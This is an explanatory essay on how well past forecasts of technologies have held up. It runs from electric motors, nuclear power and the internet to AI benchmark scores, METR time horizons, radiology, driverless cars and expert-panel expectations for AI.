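Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, and they took about forty years to learn how best to use them. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In the 1890s some began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive, and took the shafts down. They could then place machines in the order of the work and use the space overhead for cranes.

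The table shows electric motors' share of the horsepower that drove factory machines, using figures from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982). The last column shows how much manufacturing output per hour of work had grown over the previous ten years.

| Year | Electric share | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 27% |
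| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose from a twentieth to more than half, while productivity growth slowed slightly. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72%. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made this delay famous. The economist Robert Solow had said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electric dynamos.

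David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, mainly blame the old factories for the slow start. Owners could not profitably replace a mill with years of use left just to get a better layout, so many added motors to buildings designed for shafts. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper from about 1914 to 1917, and in the 1920s firms had the money and confidence to build new plants. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause.

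Rising wages were another common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier, so employers had good reason to hire more carefully and waste less of their workers' time. David and Wright think the surge came from electricity and this largely independent change in the labor market together, so we can't credit the whole 72% to motors.

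Many factories that bought electric motors underestimated the benefit because they were thinking about coal. In one of Devine's sources, an engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company said in 1901 that many factories had bought its equipment because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20% to 60%. Fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 60% saving would have cut total costs by less than 2%. But factories that installed motors often reported 20% or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

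Engineers also misjudged the timing, in both directions. In the 1890s most of them advised against separate motors for any but the largest machines, partly because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving a group of machines ("group drive"). By 1904 the enthusiast G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. But group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, more than twenty years later.

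In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) calls this sort of impatience "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age. Enthusiasts see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When results come slowly, other people conclude that the technology was never any good. This fits the reading of Amara's law as a swing in public mood, in which the law's two halves describe different people.

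### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) extends the story of the factories into a model of general purpose technologies, which spread through many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Before firms benefit from such a technology, they must retrain staff and redesign how they work, and official statistics mostly miss this investment.

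The problem arises because economists measure productivity growth as a remainder:

g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth of output, capital and labour, and s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid to capital and labour. Any growth in output that the measured inputs don't explain counts as productivity growth, g_A.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The manager takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign the process, and output falls to 90. Recorded productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers were producing something of value. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 112 units. Recorded productivity rises by 24%, although part of the increase is a return on the previous year's redesign. The error in measured productivity is negative at first and then positive, so its graph looks roughly like a letter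 J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a company buys computers for $1 million and its market value rises by $3 million, they infer that much of the difference is the value of training and reorganisation. They later estimated the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software in America, and put the true level of productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3% a year, which is not enough to turn a decade of slow productivity growth into a fast one.

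The method assumes that investors value companies correctly. If they overpay for technology shares, or if a company is valuable because it has a monopoly, the model will wrongly count the extra value as hidden investment.

The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, raised a more general objection to blaming a slowdown on the statistics. Statisticians have always missed some improvements in the quality of goods, so these omissions can explain a slowdown only if statisticians now miss much more than they used to. The J-curve could answer this objection, because the measurement error it describes is largest while hidden investment is growing fastest, but only if the estimated error is large enough.

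A similar pattern may be appearing with AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted AI in industry had disruptions first and improvements later. But a dip does not guarantee a later rise. If the ten workers had spent their year on a useless redesign, recorded productivity would have fallen by the same 10%, and no one could have told from that year's figures alone whether the redesign was useful.

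### Keynes on life in 2030

In 1930, early in the Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that he expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. That requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. American income per person has since grown by about 2% a year, which compounds to a factor of 6.7 over the 96 years to 2026. British income has grown more slowly but is also within Keynes's range.

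Keynes also thought that people this rich would hardly need to work, and that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy most people's wish to keep busy. With four years left in the century his forecast covered, full-time employees in Britain and the United States still work around 40 hours a week. He greatly overestimated how much the working week, a basic institution, would change.

Keynes's forecast was less fanciful than it now seems. Economic historians estimate that the American full-time week fell from about 62 hours in 1870 to 48 in 1929. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 24 hours in 2030, so Keynes exaggerated a change that was already under way. The decline nearly stopped after the middle of the twentieth century. Keynes knew that people might go on working to keep ahead of their neighbours, but thought this would matter less once everyone had enough. Some of the leisure came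 through changes such as longer education, paid holidays and retirement, which a weekly figure leaves out.

Keynes made his forecast on the condition that there would be no important wars and no important growth in population. The Second World War began nine years after the essay, and the world's population has since quadrupled. But incomes reached the predicted range anyway, so these failed assumptions do little to explain why the working week did not fall to fifteen hours.

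### The car, the suburb and the 1937 report

Americans expected a great deal of the car from early on. According to Flink's *Car Culture*, by 1907 they commonly called it a necessity and wanted far more cars than the industry could make. The United States had only 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910, about one for every 200 people, but more than 26 million by 1929. Flink argues that popular demand for a mass-market car existed long before Ford's Model T met it, so the public does not seem to have underestimated how many people would want one.

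Planners seem to have underestimated what cars would do to cities. The sociologist William Ogburn, who had earlier described cultural lag, made this complaint in 1937 as research director of a US government report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. According to *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper account of the report, Ogburn thought that with more foresight the country could have built wider roads and planned its metropolitan areas better.

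Unlike most old forecasts, the report focused on social effects. It selected thirteen inventions for study and also discussed the future of familiar ones such as the car. The table compares some of its predictions with what happened.

| Invention | Expected effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Car | The metropolitan area is only in its infancy | Suburbs housed about 15% of Americans in 1940 and 50% in 2000 |
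| Mechanical cotton picker | Displaced southern workers may flood northern and western cities | Machines took over the harvest by the late 1960s, and millions of Black southerners moved away |
| Television | Theatres in millions of homes, and more propaganda | Nearly 90% of American households had a set by 1960 |
| Car trailer | New habits of living and working for vast numbers of people, in a few years | Mobile homes are about 6% of American dwellings |
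| Facsimile | Newspapers printed out in the home | Never became common |

The report made good forecasts about the car, the cotton picker and television, all of which took decades to have their full effect. It overestimated the trailer and facsimile newspapers. By 1947 Ogburn had doubts about facsimile newspapers. In an article quoted in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he noted that people already had a cheap substitute, the ordinary printed newspaper.

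Most of these forecasts are too vague to score properly. The report said that air conditioning "may or may not" encourage factories to move to warmer regions, which would be true whatever happened. The forecast about metropolitan areas got the direction right but gave no amount. Suburban growth also depended on later political decisions, such as the act of 1956 that authorised 41,000 miles of interstate highway, although it was already fast before then. The suburbs of Minneapolis and St Paul doubled in population between 1940 and 1950, while the two cities grew by only 7%.

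A forecast may be right for the wrong reason. Many Black southerners left for wartime factory jobs before planters bought mechanical cotton pickers in large numbers. Historians disagree about how much the machines drove workers out and how much planters bought machines because workers had already left.

Ogburn's team also tried to estimate how long inventions take to matter. For 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, an average of 24 years passed before the first practical use, 14 more before commercial success, and another 12 before important use, or about 50 years in all. The team chose them by a vote on the most useful inventions of the period, so the averages describe successful inventions and don't show how many others had working models but never became important.

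### The internet and recorded music

By the mid-1990s, both optimists and skeptics about the internet were confident in their predictions. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1996 that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the American economy, perhaps a once-in-a-century event. In 1998 Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had, and Kay suggested that technology was advancing no faster than in earlier decades and that people were "victims of our own hype".

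David's comparison with electricity amounted to a cautious long-run forecast. He calculated that by the late 1980s computers had spread through American business about as far as electric motors had spread through factories by 1900, and he thought strong productivity growth could well follow. It did, with American output per hour growing by roughly 3% a year from the mid-1990s to 2004, but growth then fell to about half that rate for fifteen years. The productivity surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of fast growth that continued into the 1970s.

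Krugman clearly expected too little. It is less clear whether Kay was wrong, because the internet changed how people shop, find news and meet partners much more than it changed measured productivity. Someone who forecast only productivity in 1998 might have been right that the internet would have little effect on it over twenty years, and still have missed most of what happened.

Investors made the opposite mistake to Krugman. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares peaked in March 2000, lost more than three-quarters of its value by late 2002, and did not pass its old peak until 2015. Their enthusiasm was premature by about fifteen years, which is longer than people usually mean by "the short run". Online shopping grew more slowly than they had hoped, from about 1% of American retail sales in 2000 to about 16% in 2024.

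Predicting a network is easier than predicting the businesses and habits that will grow up around it. Greenstein argues that nobody in 1995 could have foreseen today's commercial internet, but some people had predicted much of the technology. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, credit the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who died in 1984, with forecasting many of the major technical developments of the last years of the twentieth century.

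Recorded music followed a less direct path. After Napster appeared in 1999, record companies' revenues soon fell and many lawsuits followed. Greenstein thinks an observer at that point could reasonably have decided that people had exaggerated the technology's importance. Licensing arrangements for both the songs and the audio format later changed the situation. Companies with patents on a newer format, AAC, pooled them and offered standard terms, which made AAC a practical basis for Apple's iPod and iTunes shop. Subscription streaming has since replaced most purchases.

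Whether people underestimated the effect depends on how we measure it. American record sales were worth about $15 billion in 1999, less than half that in the mid-2010s, and about $17 billion in 2023. After inflation, the industry is still much smaller than it was before Napster. But listeners can now hear almost any recording immediately for a monthly fee. A forecaster in 2002 who expected the industry to shrink would have been right about sales but could easily have missed the change in how people listen.

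### Power too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it was not too much to expect that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". David, writing in 2000, thought the computer was the first technology since then to capture the public's imagination as deeply as nuclear energy had.

In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had just over 100. Nuclear power now supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, down from a peak of about 17% in the 1990s, and households are still billed for the electricity they use. Reactors proved expensive to build, demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and accidents turned many voters against nuclear power.

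People who bought the first factory motors and people who promised cheap nuclear electricity both paid too much attention to fuel. The factory buyers expected too little because they focused on saving coal, and fuel was a small part of production costs. Nuclear fuel was cheap, but reactors and power lines were not, so people who focused on fuel expected too much.

Supersonic travel also fell short of expectations. Boeing designed the 747 in the 1960s so that airlines could easily convert it to carry freight, because many in the industry expected supersonic aircraft to take over the passenger routes. Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to serve for long, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it.

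The historian Henry Adams made an even bolder forecast in 1909. He had noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he extended the trend to technology and thought in general. He concluded that by 2025 or earlier progress would become "a straight line to infinity", as Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable*. People often underestimate exponential growth, but Adams assumed it would never level off.

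### Testing Amara's law on these cases

The table gives the direction of error for the clearest of these expectations.

| Expectation | Horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines will soon have their own motors (1904) | Short | Too high |
| Trailers will change how vast numbers of people live (1937) | A few years | Too high |
| The internet will matter no more than the fax machine (1998) | 7 years | Too low |
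| The main benefit of motors will be lower coal bills (1890s) | Not stated | Too low |
| Progress will become infinite (1909) | Up to 116 years | Too high |
| Incomes will rise four to eight times (1930) | 100 years | About right |
| People will work fifteen hours a week (1930) | 100 years | Too high |
| Electricity will be too cheap to meter (1954) | A generation | Too high |
| The United States will have 1,000 reactors (early 1970s) | Under 30 years | Too high |

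Two of the three short-run forecasts were too high, as Amara's law predicts. The law also predicts that long-run forecasts will be too low, but none of the five with a stated long horizon was. The law therefore has important exceptions, including a forecast about working hours, the sort of slow institutional change it ought to cover. These cases don't show that long-run overestimates are common, because technologies that disappointed people were deliberately included in the table.

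Ridley and others who illustrate the law start from successful inventions, which can make unbiased forecasts look biased. Suppose that in 1900 someone expected each of 100 inventions to have an effect of 20, on some scale of social importance, by 1950. Ten turned out to have an effect of 110 and the other ninety an effect of 10. The average effect was (10 × 110 + 90 × 10)/100 = 20, so the forecaster had no bias. But few people remember the ninety inventions whose effects were overestimated, and a historian who looks only at the ten famous ones will find that the forecaster underestimated each by 90 points.

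The same choice of examples can also produce the short-run half of the law. Even the successful inventions probably had little effect in their first five years, so their early enthusiasts will seem to have expected too much too soon.

A list written in advance avoids this problem. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy notes that Kahn's biographer called the book the most important work in its field. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002), a panel of technologists and futurists judged the list and rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Most of the other innovations had not arrived, so Kahn and Wiener had expected too much over those 33 years.

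However, such lists tend to err the other way. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations because they had high hopes for them, and the things people have the highest hopes for disappoint more often than average. A list also cannot include what nobody has thought of. Computers, antibiotics and nuclear energy were not among the thirteen inventions in Ogburn's report, so scoring those thirteen would miss what may have been its largest underestimates.

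Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined a broader collection of American predictions. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. If people generally underestimated change, predictions that things would stay the same should have failed more often. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical experts did little better than anyone else.

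The technology itself also does not seem to improve faster in the long run than its past record suggests. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) tested a statistical rule that forecasts technologies by extending their past rates of improvement. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. If people do underestimate the long-run effects of technology, they are probably misjudging how society will use it.

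A narrower version of Amara's law fits the evidence better. When a technology does transform society, early enthusiasts have often expected results too soon, and many people have missed its most important effects. Electrification fits this pattern well, and the internet fairly well. But to apply the rule to a new technology, a forecaster must first judge whether it will transform society. That judgment can be wrong, since nuclear power looked like a very good candidate in 1954.

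## AI's progress and adoption so far, compared with forecasts

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but some of the best-known predictions about its effects on work and transport were far too early. In 2021 a group of forecasters thought AI would take about four years to solve half of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it took less than one. In 2016 an eminent AI researcher said people should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are now in short supply.

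### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI models. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two most notable, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, are MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The table compares the forecasts for 2022 with the results. It also includes three median forecasts for the end of 2025 from a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked these three forecasts.

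| Benchmark | Date | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Cybench (computer security) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The 2022 results on MATH and MMLU were both far outside the range that the forecasters thought likely. The MATH forecast missed partly because Google announced the model that achieved the result on the last day that counted. But the forecasters had not expected a score of about 52% until June 2025, so they would have underestimated progress even if the announcement had come slightly later. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster complained that the contest's software limited how wide a range people could give, and thought there was a 40% chance that a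 wider range would have included the MMLU result. Progress was slower than expected on another benchmark, which tested image recognition on deliberately misleading pictures.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it ran in 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts. The institute checked the short-range forecasts in 2025. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. For the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, the median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The same people expected green hydrogen to become cheap much sooner than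 it has, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

The forecasts for 2025 were better, and the one for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. By then forecasters had seen several years of steep improvement. Exponential growth bias may have contributed to the earlier errors, but a score jump from 7% to 50% in a year would surprise almost anyone.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

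Many benchmarks are now too easy to track further progress. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, instead measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, records how long they take, and sets AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon, h, is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve METR fits gives the probability of success as

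p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI takes to do them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

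In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the longest would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. So even someone who had correctly extended the earlier exponential trend would have predicted too little progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster admits that a mid-January prediction of time horizons already looked clearly too low by early March.

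Some of the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models did worse on the new tasks and recent models did better. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The figures for individual models are also very uncertain. In April, Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's margin of error for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

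Some researchers thought growth was about to slow. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Such a curve rises ever more steeply until an inflection point, then gradually levels off. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published.

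A curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. Leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve should level off at three to four hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of nearly five hours, though with a wide margin of error, for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model not among the fifteen. The latest horizon, 27 hours, is several times higher than the level at which the curve should flatten.

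Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, which multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the skill of working through a problem in steps before answering. This model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast fell below METR's trend from July. Four months later, growth on METR's tasks shows no sign of slowing. The data count against this model too, but it is hard to refute because it allows a new breakthrough to restart growth. Ge and colleagues offered both curves as plausible alternatives to exponential growth, not as firm forecasts.

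*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not yet appeared. Growth may level off later. METR avoids fitting S-shaped curves because, until growth has visibly slowed, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of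 the evidence METR had found most informative.

### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are better defined than most work. Each comes with clear instructions and a computer can score the result, whereas employees often have to find out what their employer wants. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition, and that few have penalties for mistakes. METR's latest tests include some open-ended work, such as designing a new way to evaluate AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

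OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports AI agents' estimated success rates on its own researchers' tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put these figures into METR's formula, treating every task in each group as having a length near the middle of its range, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. It doubled about every five months, more slowly than on METR's tasks, and the latest horizon is about a twelfth of METR's.

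The gap is wider for reliable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. An employer who has to check every result may care more about the task length at 80% success than at 50%.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in all, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the evaluators are still human because AI judges, although they ranked the models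 correctly, gave one of them almost three times the score it deserved.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, or about six projects, and a freelancer could reasonably have thought then that AI was no competition. By the following summer, the best score was 16.1%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects.

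A model can do much of a job without being able to replace the person who does it. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested several models on its own staff's regular tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the criteria on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

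### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years ended in late 2026.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists working with AI detected at least as many cancers as those working without it, with 44% fewer readings of the images. But most products are designed to detect one kind of problem in one kind of scan, while a radiologist has to deal with whatever the scan contains.

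Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Training takes about five years after medical school, so the shortage would be much worse if hospitals had followed the advice. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

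Radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors and carrying out procedures. Suppose reading scans takes a third of their time and AI halves the reading time. Each scan then requires a sixth less of a radiologist's time overall. If doctors respond to the quicker service by ordering 20% more scans, the hospital will need as many radiologists as before (5/6 × 1.2 = 1). Forecasters who considered only the technology would have missed this increase in demand.

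### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s several companies gave dates for driverless cars.

| Who | Prediction, made in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | A car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| Ford | Cars without steering wheels will carry paying passengers by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
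| John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides will be in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its driverless-car division in 2021 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | Private car ownership will all but end in major American cities by 2025 | About nine in ten American households still have a car |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, up from about 50,000 in mid-2024. Despite this fast growth, Waymo was still providing only about 0.2% as many rides as Uber, which arranges over 30 million trips a day worldwide.

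Musk's forecast was mainly about capability, and it was too high, so these forecasts do not fit neatly into a pattern of people underestimating what AI can do and overestimating its effects. Driving demands much more reliability than a benchmark does. A model that fails on 5% of a set of mathematics problems is still impressive, but nobody would buy a car that failed on 5% of its trips. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for every road death, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars are safer.

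Zimmer's forecast about car ownership, which concerned a slow social change, was the furthest off. Even if the technology had arrived on time, people would have kept cars they had already paid for, and families would still have wanted a car where they could leave a child seat.

### Personal use and productivity

People have taken up AI for personal use very quickly. By October 2025, less than three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025 that 55% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. They put the figure at 20% for personal computers three years after the IBM PC went on sale, and at 30% for the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison is slightly biased in AI's favor, because a chatbot runs on a phone or computer that people already own, whereas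 an early PC cost thousands of dollars.

In the same survey, people spent only 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI. Companies have been slower than individuals to adopt it. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later.

Economy-wide productivity growth has barely changed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This is above the pre-pandemic rate of about 1.5% but close to the average since 1947. Official figures may miss some of the early benefit, as in the J-curve.

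A modest benefit would also be hard to detect. Bick and colleagues estimated that AI was saving about 1.6% of all working hours by 2025. If all that time went into extra output, and the savings had built up over three years, AI would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. But growth also varies from year to year. If its standard deviation is 1.5 points, the average over three years has a standard error of 1.5/√3, or about 0.9 points, which is larger than the effect. It would take 36 years of data for half a point to equal two standard errors.

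### What a few years can show

It is too early to test the long-run half of Amara's law on generative AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody can score a ten-year forecast made then until 2032. For electric motors in American factories, the same stage came in 1887, four years after the first motors and more than thirty years before the surge in productivity.

Very different futures can also produce nearly the same early figures. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth every year in one case, while in another its contribution starts at 0.3 points in the first year and grows steadily, doubling every five years. After four years, AI has raised output per hour by 1.2% in the first case and 1.5% in the second, a difference too small to detect. After twenty-five years, the gains are 8% and 84%.

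The forecasts are not a random sample either. People still quote Hinton's remark and Musk's promise because they were wrong, while a cautious prediction in 2016 that radiologists would keep their jobs was less likely to be quoted. Benchmarks are also a biased selection, because researchers design them to be difficult for current models, which leaves scores more room to rise than to fall. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and an unexpected improvement in language models would have made most of their AI forecasts too low at once.

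Some forecasts of AI's capabilities have been too high. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. A list of forecasts starting in the 1960s would look very different from one starting in 2021.

The forecasters also had different motives. Steinhardt's forecasters and the institute's were trying to be accurate, while the executives who promised driverless cars had investors to attract. We therefore can't tell whether people underestimate capabilities and overestimate social effects, or whether people in forecasting contests are just more cautious than people with something to sell. A better test would ask the same people, on the same day, what the best AI will score on a benchmark in five years and how many radiologists will be working then.

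## What expert panels and the public expect of AI by 2030, 2040 and 2050

To learn whether people misjudge AI itself or its effects on society, researchers need forecasts of both from the same people. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected them about once a month since June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, plans to continue the panel until 2028. Few of the forecasts can be checked yet, so they mostly show what people believe.

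### Who is on the panel and how questions resolve

The first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and pays them $2,000 a year if they answer every survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

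Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the researchers' lists took part. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these people's answers less weight, the results barely changed. But weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who find AI exciting may be more willing to fill in a monthly survey about it. The members of the public were also unusual, since most had been especially diligent participants in the institute's earlier studies.

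For an uncertain quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use, each person gives a middle estimate, a low figure that they think has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high figure that they think has a 25% chance of being too low. The scoring rule gives people a reason to report all three honestly. Suppose someone's low figure is 20%. The penalty is 2.5 (a quarter of the 10-point error) if the true figure is 30%, and 7.5 (three-quarters of the error) if it is 10%. Since the penalty for guessing too high is three times the penalty for guessing too low by the same amount, people do best by choosing a low figure that they think is three times as likely to be too low as too high.

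The researchers settle questions with published data where they can. Where no data exist, they will ask the panel to estimate the true figure when the date arrives. For some later questions, they may score people by comparing their answers with those of other panelists. Someone could then score well by predicting the panel's opinion, even if that opinion was wrong.

### AI compared with electricity and the printing press

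In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the writer and forecaster Nate Silver, on which each level stands for a much larger effect than the one below, as with earthquake magnitudes. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The table shows the average probabilities from the second survey.

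| AI's effect by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Technology of the millennium | The printing press | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |

In 2025, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least a technology of the century, and in 2026 they gave 70%. The estimate rose not only because different people answered, since the average expected level also rose among those who took part both times. It went from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century.

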